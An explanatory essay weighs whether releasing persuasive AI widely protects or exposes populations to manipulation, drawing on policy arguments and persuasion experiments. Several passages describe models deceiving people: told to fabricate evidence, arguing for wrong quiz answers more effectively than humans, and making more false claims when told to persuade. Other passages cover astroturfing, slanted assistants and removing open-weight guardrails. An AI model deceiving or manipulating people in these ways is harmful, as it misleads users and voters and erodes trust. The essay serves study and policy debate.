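# Does making AI widely available protect populations from manipulation or expose them to it?

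## What does it mean for AI to manipulate a population, and for AI to be widely available?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. People use them to draft letters and look things up, but they can also change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found them more persuasive than champion debaters. A government, company or criminal that controls such a system therefore has some power over what other people believe, and somebody has to decide how widely to share it. Some people favour spreading the technology as far as possible, as a check on the few whom everyone else would otherwise have to trust. Their critics think this would help the people most likely to abuse it, such as propagandists and swindlers.

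### Persuasion and manipulation

Most AI researchers use "persuasion" to mean changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether by fair or unfair methods. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives an example of fair persuasion. Very few people understand how the greenhouse effect works, so a chatbot that explains it to someone who doubts climate change may change that person's view. The doubter can check the explanation and say afterwards what made the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives an example of manipulation, in which Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice and do what he wants. This is commonly called gaslighting. Irving need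 not lie to Tonya about the choice itself, because he has damaged her ability to make it.

Researchers define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits the word to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Jones and Bergen use the word more broadly, partly because a person or machine instructed to change someone's opinion is likely to mix fair and unfair methods. They also doubt that there is a clear line between the two. For example, a leaflet can mislead through its selection of facts even if every fact in it is true.

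This makes manipulation hard to measure. In the main experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader (typically for about 14 minutes), and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, in percentage points. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is eight points. The effect would be the same whether the statistics that moved people were sound or invented.

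Measuring manipulation would require judging how a change in someone's views came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most earlier work looked at either persuasion or deception, and that a proper test must separate manipulation from other persuasion, work out how it does harm, and find something to count. This is much harder than asking people for a rating twice. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their AI systems to persuade by supplying information, which is on its face a legitimate method. Their results show a capability that a manipulator could use, but they are much weaker evidence of how far outright manipulation would shift people's views.

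In the argument over availability, the manipulator is usually a person or an organisation, and AI is the instrument. But a system can also mislead people when nobody wants it to, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient after long conversations with it, though Google had not intended this.

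### Three routes to a public

Manipulating a population is different from manipulating Tonya. A manipulator doesn't have to convert everyone, since a small average shift can be enough in a close election, but does have to reach the public. Simon thinks getting people's attention is the harder problem, and that persuading them is comparatively easy once they are listening. AI can reach a public by three routes, which differ considerably in how hard it is to get that attention.

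One way AI can manipulate a population is through direct conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and influence operations (organised, usually covert efforts to shift opinion in a target population) reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can ask questions, store the answers, and hold back an argument until it has enough information to present it well (Jones and Bergen). But the target has to reply, and most people ignore messages from strangers.

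False accounts avoid that difficulty because the AI writes posts and comments for invented people, and readers come across them in places where they were already reading. No single post has to convince anyone. Some psychological research suggests that repetition alone makes a claim more believable. Burtell and Woodside add that a large number of posts makes an opinion look more popular than it is, and people tend to conform to what they think others around them believe. This practice, called "astroturfing", is older than language models, but it used to require a large staff. Jones and Bergen report an expectation that cheap text will expand existing operations and attract newcomers, including firms that sell propaganda as a service.

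The remaining route needs no campaign, because people come to the chatbot themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they are already inclined to trust the answers. Jones and Bergen worry that users will come to defer to such systems while the owners sell advertisers control over the slant of the answers. Companion chatbots go further by playing the part of a friend or partner. One of them, Xiaoice, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020, and its developers counted an average of 23 conversational turns per session, compared with nine when people text one another. Burtell and Woodside imagine such a companion asking its user what they thought of a televised debate, then steering the conversation towards doubts about one candidate.

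Anyone with access to a capable model can try the first two routes, but only an assistant's owner, or someone able to pressure the owner, can slant its everyday answers for all its users at once. Wider access to models therefore immediately increases the number of people who could send such messages and posts. It weakens an assistant owner's influence only if users switch to other assistants.

### Degrees of availability

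A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine its answers. Anyone who has the file of weights has the model, so availability depends largely on who has that file and what its owner lets everyone else do with the model.

At the closed end, only the company that owns a model has access to it. The company can see every use and stop any of them. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, so they cannot study it or prepare for it, and they have to rely on the company's account of what its staff do with it.

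At the next level of availability, the owner admits only selected customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Similarly, only organisations that pass Anthropic's verification can use Claude Mythos 5.2 directly. The owner knows who each customer is and can end any customer's access.

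The next point on the scale is the public hosted service, where the model stays on its owner's computers and anyone who signs up can send it requests. Claude Fable 5.2 is available in this way. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so a single model can sit at two points on the scale. The owner no longer knows who most of the users are, but it can still watch the requests, refuse some of them, cut off an account, or change the model for everybody overnight. It cannot easily see where the text goes next. If someone uses the service to write a thousand friendly comments about a candidate, the false accounts that post them are somewhere else. The same control that lets the owner refuse a fraudster also lets it tilt the answers that honest users get.

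At the open end, the owner releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. The Beijing company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the remaining conditions. A business that sells access to the model and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. These licence terms bind companies with lawyers, but an anonymous propagandist can ignore them.

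Once someone has downloaded the model, Moonshot can't see how they use it or withdraw it. Developers usually train models to refuse certain requests, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can remove such guardrails. Users can also train a model further (post-training) to give it particular behaviour, such as being more persuasive.

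Not everyone who can download a model can run it. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model from the same company, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a recommended set-up of 64 or more specialised chips. A state or a well-funded firm can manage that, but most private citizens will have to use a weaker model that fits on one machine or rent the large one from a company that hosts a copy. That company, rather than Moonshot, can then monitor customers' use and refuse requests, though a customer who is refused can try another host.

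### How far the open models trail

Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models, and American developers come next. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones. He took each open model's score on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

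Three months is probably a low estimate of the lag. On a different Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. American export rules have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and American companies have made it harder to train rival models on their models' output. The gap also varies by skill. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the group's May estimate of a four-month average lag since January 2026 and its October finding of a six- to seven-month lag for hacking. These figures cover general ability and computer security, so they don't show whether persuasiveness follows the same timetable, which matters a great deal to the dispute.

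### Why persuasion is a hard case

A dual-use technology can be used for good or harm, so giving people access for one purpose also gives them access for the other. Hacking skill is a standard example, because someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. Developers can still modestly reduce a model's hacking skill, because they can recognise cybersecurity data and remove it from training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the released version solves 81 per cent of the problems on a cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5 per cent for the unrestricted version.

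It is hard to say what the material would be for persuasion, because argument, rhetoric and emotional appeal appear throughout the text that models learn from. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage over human experts mainly to how much information it can deliver quickly. Broad knowledge and fluent explanation also make an assistant useful to a student or a patient, so a developer who trained them away would have little left to sell.

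Persuasive AI has good uses. In one of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. Simon mentions helping people to give up smoking. Researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, though other researchers have used them to make people believe such theories. The difference between an honest advocate and an impostor often lies outside the text, in whether the claims are true and whether the sender is who the reader thinks. The owner of a hosted model can catch crude cases, such as a request for five hundred comments from invented pensioners, but a request for a persuasive leaflet on immigration reads the same whether it comes from a legitimate party or a foreign intelligence service.

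An AI that can persuade people honestly can also manipulate them, so the choice is about who gets access to it, and people fear two opposite outcomes. One is a single manipulator with no rival. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, warns of a milder version, in which a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. The public might then never hear the objection that would have changed their minds, and would have no way of noticing that it was missing. The other fear is of many manipulators with no restraint. Disinformation and fraud have always needed human workers, who are slow and cost money, and a capable model removes much of that limit for anyone who can get one. If they have downloaded the model, no owner can refuse their requests.

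## What is the argument for giving persuasive AI to everyone?

Supporters of wide release mostly accept that persuasive AI is dangerous. They would prefer that nobody could use it to manipulate the public, or that only a trustworthy institution could run it, but they don't expect either to happen. They are making a second-best argument, which is an argument for an option that would be inferior if the ideal were attainable. Various people have put forward parts of it since 2015, and the parts fit together like this:

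1. Somebody will build AI that can persuade people on a large scale.
2. No government, company or person is trustworthy enough to be its only holder.
3. A ban would probably not last, and neither would control by an institution that answers to the public.
4. If many people hold comparable systems, they will check one another.
5. So the least bad option is maximal proliferation, meaning that anyone may have the technology.

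These premises don't quite establish the conclusion. Rivals might check one another and still leave a great deal of manipulation, perhaps more than a single controller would have committed. There is also a middle ground, in which a few competing companies hold the best systems under rules about who may use them. A supporter of release has to show that this would fail too, either because the companies would act together or because a government could pressure all of them.

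### The theory of the second best

In a 1956 paper, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of the conditions for an ideal outcome can't be met, satisfying all the others is generally not the best choice. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) gives the example of a cook who starts on a chocolate cake and finds that there is no chocolate. The cook would do better to buy a cake or make something else than to carry on with the rest of the recipe.

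Lancaster's own example was an economy with a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly whose prices the government sets. These could be bakeries, a railway and a bus company. In an ideal economy, every price would equal marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. But the railway overcharges, so if the government set bus fares at marginal cost, buses would be too cheap compared with trains and too many people would take them. The best bus fare is therefore above marginal cost.

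An ideal arrangement for persuasive AI might have few holders, all of whom answered to the public. If accountability is unattainable, the number of holders shouldn't necessarily still be small, because a small group that answers to nobody could be worse than a large one. The theory of second best therefore rebuts a common objection to release, that fewer holders must always be safer. The theory applies here because the value of having few holders depends on whether they are accountable. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that getting as close to the ideal as possible can still be the right policy where each good thing has a value that doesn't depend on the others.

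None of this shows that release is better. Lipsey writes in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that the theorem holds for any objective and leaves few if any general rules, so one has to know the details of the case. The theorem is as much a problem for supporters of release as for opponents. An ideal public debate might give everyone equal tools of persuasion, equal money and an equal chance of being heard. Giving everyone the tools while money and audiences stay unequal is the kind of piecemeal step that Lipsey and Lancaster warned about.

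Not knowing whether release would help or harm is no reason to release either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed that policymakers who can't tell which way to move should follow the rule that would be best under ideal conditions. Lipsey replied that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving things as they are. Ng assumed that the damage grows faster the further a policy strays from the best attainable one. Suppose the damage is the square of the distance, and current policy is three steps away. A step in the right direction cuts the damage from 9 to 4, a gain of 5, while a step in the wrong direction raises it from 9 to 16, a loss of 7, so a policymaker who can only guess the direction should stay put. Lipsey adds that the damage from any one policy must eventually level off, and past that point this argument for staying put no longer holds.

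### From OpenAI's founding to George Hotz

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. In an email a month later, he wrote that a distributed future seemed safest. He also proposed a board of five people, including himself and Musk, to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious.

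*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun) quotes a biography of Musk that describes the two men discussing over dinner whether a few corporate AI systems would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many competing systems would act as checks and balances. In December OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit that, in the wording on its website, wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The press release reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) has "as is possible safely", and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's site the next day. The word "safely" left the founders room to withhold something they thought dangerous.

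In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the journalist Steven Levy asked Sam Altman and Elon Musk whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor too. He said that if there were only one supremely powerful AI and Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract him. This is an analogy with human society rather than evidence about AI, and human society also has police and courts to contain bad actors.

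The founders were talking about the power of AI in general. George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking into the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, applied the argument to manipulation in a 2023 debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Hotz thinks that AI will keep improving unless a catastrophe stops it, so people can influence only who gets it. He said that if only trusted people may run powerful AI, they will rule him the way a farmer rules chickens, through greater intelligence.

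What worried him most was future "psyops", a military term for operations to influence what people think. He thought his best defence would be an AI in his own room, on his own side. Spam was his everyday example. It increasingly reads as though a person had written it, Google's filter misses it, and the big companies have their own messages to push. An AI that he owned and ran would work for him. (Hotz also said that a weaker intelligence can't stand up to a stronger one, which is a problem for this plan.)

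Hotz distrusted governments because they have killed far more people than all serial killers combined. He thought only extreme tyranny could enforce a worldwide ban, and he would rather die than live under it. He also argued that a system a hundred times more intelligent than everybody else could take any amount of power, but if everyone had one, the systems would thwart each other much as people do now.

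Hotz also accepted a condition that goes well beyond publishing models. He would support a legal limit on any organisation's share of the world's computing power, perhaps 20 per cent, because an organisation with 51 per cent could dominate everyone else. This is hard to reconcile with his distrust of governments, since a government would have to inspect the data centres and enforce the limit. If governments can do that reliably, they may also be able to regulate persuasive AI directly.

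### Zuckerberg, LeCun and a change of practice

In a 2024 letter about Meta's open Llama models, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open source would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also thought it futile to close American models to keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a model that fits on a thumb drive is relatively easy to steal (quoted in Hasnain, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and argued that they would need many different ones for the same reason that they need a diverse press.

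Zuckerberg and Hotz disagree about who would check whom. Zuckerberg wrote that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors with less. This might protect people from a fraudster, but Hotz fears those same governments and institutions. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to stay in power. Chaudhry added that disinformation is a much greater danger in countries with young institutions and little money. In Zuckerberg's account, the only check on a large manipulator is another large actor that happens to be more benevolent.

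Both companies have since moved away from releasing their best work. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had written in an email reproduced by Willison (2024) that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that sharing the science was useful for recruitment in the meantime. A later OpenAI mission statement promised to distribute the benefits of artificial general intelligence as widely as possible, rather than the AI itself. This is a much weaker safeguard against manipulation, because someone who gets free medical advice from a company's model benefits from it but gains no check on how the company uses it. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its strongest ones as hosted services.

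Zuckerberg had said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to publish. Meta's leading models, the Muse family, are now proprietary. In August 2026, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), the company returned to open release with Glimmer, a series of smaller models that learned from the larger Muse Spark. The public therefore gets a weaker system than the one Meta keeps, although Zuckerberg's argument assumed the two would be similar. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best products to themselves, so this doesn't refute the case for release, but anyone relying on that case has to ask whether those with the best models will keep publishing them.

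### The early replies

Six days after OpenAI's announcement, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, answered it with a parable. Some people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they pay for the invention of a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and send every household the instructions. A small mistake in assembly destroys a hemisphere, and within a week people in both hemispheres have made that mistake. In the AI equivalent, a careful developer publishes unfinished work and a careless one downloads it and skips the safety tests, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast development goes.

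Most of Alexander's essay concerns AI that nobody can control, which would be a danger of release even if release made manipulation rarer. He conceded that if AI improved slowly and remained easy to control, the important question would be who controlled it, and openness would make the most sense. Bill Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* defended openness on roughly those grounds. Hibbard expected early human-level AI to need so much computing power that only a few institutions could run it, so a secret system would be hard to hide and governments could stop it. This argument is less reassuring about propaganda, because a propagandist can use a model that somebody else has already trained, and false accounts work only if nobody recognises them as false.

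Alexander also thought that people exaggerated the danger of a single controller. Many had feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. A government can also break up or regulate a company that grows too powerful. But unlike Microsoft with Windows, a company with unrivalled persuasive AI could use it to sway the voters and politicians who would have to approve the regulation.

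The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed openness more thoroughly in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He mainly discussed the publication of code and research, but much of his analysis also applies to models. He agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, but objected that it also makes the race closer. If a developer needs six months to make a system safe and its rivals are right behind, it can't stop that long without losing its lead to somebody less careful.

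Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would restrain one another on humanity's behalf. Modern humans competed with each other, but this did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet. If the AIs are copies of one design, they may all have the same flaw, and openness makes copying easier. A million people could download the same model to persuade others, and all spread whatever slant its developer had trained into it while seeming to speak independently.

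Bostrom's point about computing power is an even stronger objection to the hope that release will make the sides more equal. When everyone has the same software, they still differ in hardware and data, and the wealthy and powerful tend to have more hardware. A government that can run a thousand times as many conversations as its critics still has an enormous advantage after release. Bostrom also thought that a balance among rival AIs might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law. If so, release still depends on the kind of trustworthy institution that its supporters had given up on.

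Leahy agreed with Hotz that manipulation was a serious near-term danger, and that a small group might use AI to gather power for bad ends. But he argued that posting a powerful discovery online would give it to the worst people alive, including the few who openly want humanity to die out. Hotz granted this but said that everyone else would get the discovery too. He compared it to the encrypted messaging app Signal, which he still considers a great good even though terrorists use it.

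Leahy replied that this depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If anyone could make a world-destroying weapon out of kitchen tools, spreading the instructions would be fatal. Hotz answered that in such a world everyone is doomed anyway. This is a poor answer, because Leahy had claimed that people might agree not to build the weapon and succeed in enforcing the agreement. Manipulation is less extreme, because no single leaflet destroys a country. A society can survive some attacks and learn from them, so the question becomes whether misleading people is easier than correcting them.

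The defenders' best answer is that powerful AI can't be kept secret. Hotz said that if he kept a powerful algorithm to himself, federal agents would come and take it, and Zuckerberg expected foreign spies to do the same. If they are right, restricting persuasive AI leaves it with the most dangerous governments and denies it to their opponents. But this argument applies only to thieves with a state's resources. An ordinary fraudster can't break into Meta, so he gains a great deal when the model is free to download.

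### A comparison with invented numbers

The argument depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that one company controls persuasive AI for ten years, with a 20 per cent chance of abusing it, and that an unrivalled manipulator would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm of restricting the AI to that company is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

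Suppose that after release, many manipulators would together do 5 units of harm a year if nobody opposed them, or 50 over the decade. Suppose also that rival persuaders and people's own AIs undo 70 per cent of that harm, which leaves 50 × 0.3 = 15 units. Release is then better by 5 units, but a moderate change in any one of these numbers would reverse the result.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Restriction becomes better if it |
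|---|---|---|
| Chance that the controller abuses its position | 20% | falls below 15% |
| Harm from an unrivalled manipulator | 100 units | falls below 75 |
| Harm from many manipulators if nobody opposes them | 50 units | rises above about 67 |
| Share of that harm that opponents undo | 70% | falls below 60% |

The comparison understates the harm from both policies. Restricted AI will leak, and if thieves and their customers do 6 units of harm, the total for restriction rises to 26. Release may fail to prevent domination, as Bostrom's point about hardware suggests. A 10 per cent chance that somebody with vastly more computing power becomes an unrivalled manipulator anyway adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, which brings the total for release to 25, almost the same as for restriction.

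In an average, a one-in-five chance of disaster also counts as no worse than a steady, moderate harm. Someone might reasonably give the disaster extra weight, because a population under a manipulator with no rivals might never discover the manipulation and so never correct it. But release can't be fully undone either, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

Evidence can narrow the estimates for some of these numbers. The harm an unrivalled manipulator could do depends on how far AI can move people's opinions, and on whether the biggest models do it much better than models an ordinary person can run. The chance of abuse depends on what whoever controls the AI would gain and who could find out. Experiments can partly show how much of this harm opponents undo, by testing whether opposing messages cancel out and whether a person's own AI catches attempts to mislead them.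 Recorded influence campaigns give some idea of how propagandists use models that anyone can get. The harm done by restriction depends on whether it keeps those models from the people it is meant to stop, or mostly from everyone else.

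## How persuasive is AI, and do the biggest models have the advantage?

Until recently, researchers couldn't tell whether AI was more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons and found too little evidence to conclude that either was more persuasive overall. The individual results varied widely, perhaps because some AI systems held conversations and others wrote a single message.

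In a harder test, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. Most of the conversations were with a human persuader or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

### AI against expert persuaders

Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy questions. The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did, and every group of human persuaders moved them less than the AI systems did.

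| Human persuaders | Help they received | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | Small bonus for the best | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |

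All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the issues they expected to argue best and spent about eight hours preparing. Of the people who began against a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their conversations had moved people and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but they weren't reliably more persuasive, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

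Limiting the AI's speed and length worked better. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that we can learn much about ordinary donations from a decision about pennies. The canvassers also had to work by text, without the voice and physical presence they would have on a doorstep.

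### Persuasion by volume of claims

Length and speed probably matter because they let the AI make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation with the unrestricted AI and 12 with the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

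This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. There are only thirteen averages, and slowing the AI changed several things at once. For example, people who waited a minute and a half for each reply had longer to think of objections. The researchers also can't say why more claims would help. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that a particular reader cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

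Newer evidence complicates the explanation that chatbots persuade by supplying information. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two American experiments with 19,145 people. Instructing models to rely on facts and evidence made some more persuasive and at least one less so: it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5, one of the best models, from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Chatbots were also more persuasive than a real campaign video. A conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees that state residents pay by about 20 points, while the video, which lasted under a minute, raised it by 13.5.

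The link with claims may also hold only for opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the eight strategies tested, the information strategy changed opinions about the petition the most but produced the fewest signatures, although all eight produced many. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Someone organising a protest may therefore not need to change anyone's opinion.

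### Whether the claims have to be true

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up, and compared their answers with the share of claims that a fact-checking system rated inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring manipulation, and it suggests that a persuader who invents evidence faces almost no penalty during the conversation.

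Lying doesn't make AI more persuasive either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. Its claims became slightly less accurate, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. But manipulators often have few true facts to support their case, so it is enough for them that false claims persuade as well as true ones.

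Falsehoods also appeared when nobody had asked for them. In the same 2025 experiments, 78 per cent of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under most instructions, but only 62 per cent were when it was told to persuade with information. An honest campaigner who asks such a model for its most persuasive case may therefore spread errors.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception directly. People took a ten-question quiz for money while a partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1 per cent when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7 per cent of the time when Claude argued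 for it and 35.4 per cent when a human did.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it was misleading quiz takers. Still, people were easier to persuade of right answers than wrong ones, and Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, which the researchers attributed to people learning that it was unreliable. This is only partly reassuring, because people may half remember the answers to a quiz, and few voters have any such check on a claim about the cost of a housing policy.

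### How long the effects last

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their opinion experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave people from the donation experiment another £1 after about four and a half months, and detected no effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated.

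In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A campaign that reached people in the last week before a vote would therefore lose little of its effect, while an attempt to change a country's beliefs would require continued conversations. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect. If they do, whoever people talk to every day would have most of the long-term influence.

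### Does a bigger model persuade better?

If persuasiveness grew quickly with a model's size, publishing smaller models would do little to check the owners of the largest. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether larger models are more persuasive in 2025, with 76,977 British participants, 707 political issues and 19 models, ranging from one small enough for a phone to the largest available in May 2025. They measured each model's scale by the computation used to train it.

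Each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. The researchers also gave a group of open models identical training in conversation, so that they differed in little except scale. Among these models, each tenfold increase added about 1.8 points. The largest Llama 3 model took around fifty times as much computation as the version with 8 billion parameters. Fifty is about 10 to the power of 1.7, so the expected difference between the two is 1.7 × 1.8, or about 3 points.

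The pattern did not clearly hold among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. For these models, the estimated gain was 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computation, with a margin of error from -1.2 to +1.9. Scale may still have helped a little, but other differences mattered much more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by only 8.6 points. The two versions were about the same size, so the improvement came from OpenAI's post-training, and it was bigger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

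A frontier developer therefore has an advantage, but mainly because of how it trains its models. The 2026 experiments are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues found much the same ranking by company in two successive sets of models, with Anthropic's Claude first and xAI's Grok last. On the minimum wage, the effects in the second set were 16.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4. Claude's effect was more than 50% larger than Grok's, although the models date from the same period. The companies don't publish their models' sizes, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

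The AI's lead over human debaters seems to come from writing a great deal very quickly, which small models can also do. But among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were reliably more accurate. If everyone used small models to persuade, the public might hear nearly as much effective argument as it would from large ones, with a larger share of false claims.

### Could anyone train a persuasive model?

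Supporters and opponents of wide release can both cite one result from the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, and added a second model to predict which of the Llama model's possible replies would change the listener's mind most. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, so it narrowed the gap between them and the small open model.

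The researchers concluded that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. This conclusion needs a large qualification, because the second model, which chose the "small" persuader's words, was a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model. The researchers had trained it through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. OpenAI could have refused the job, and nobody could have run the whole system on a laptop.

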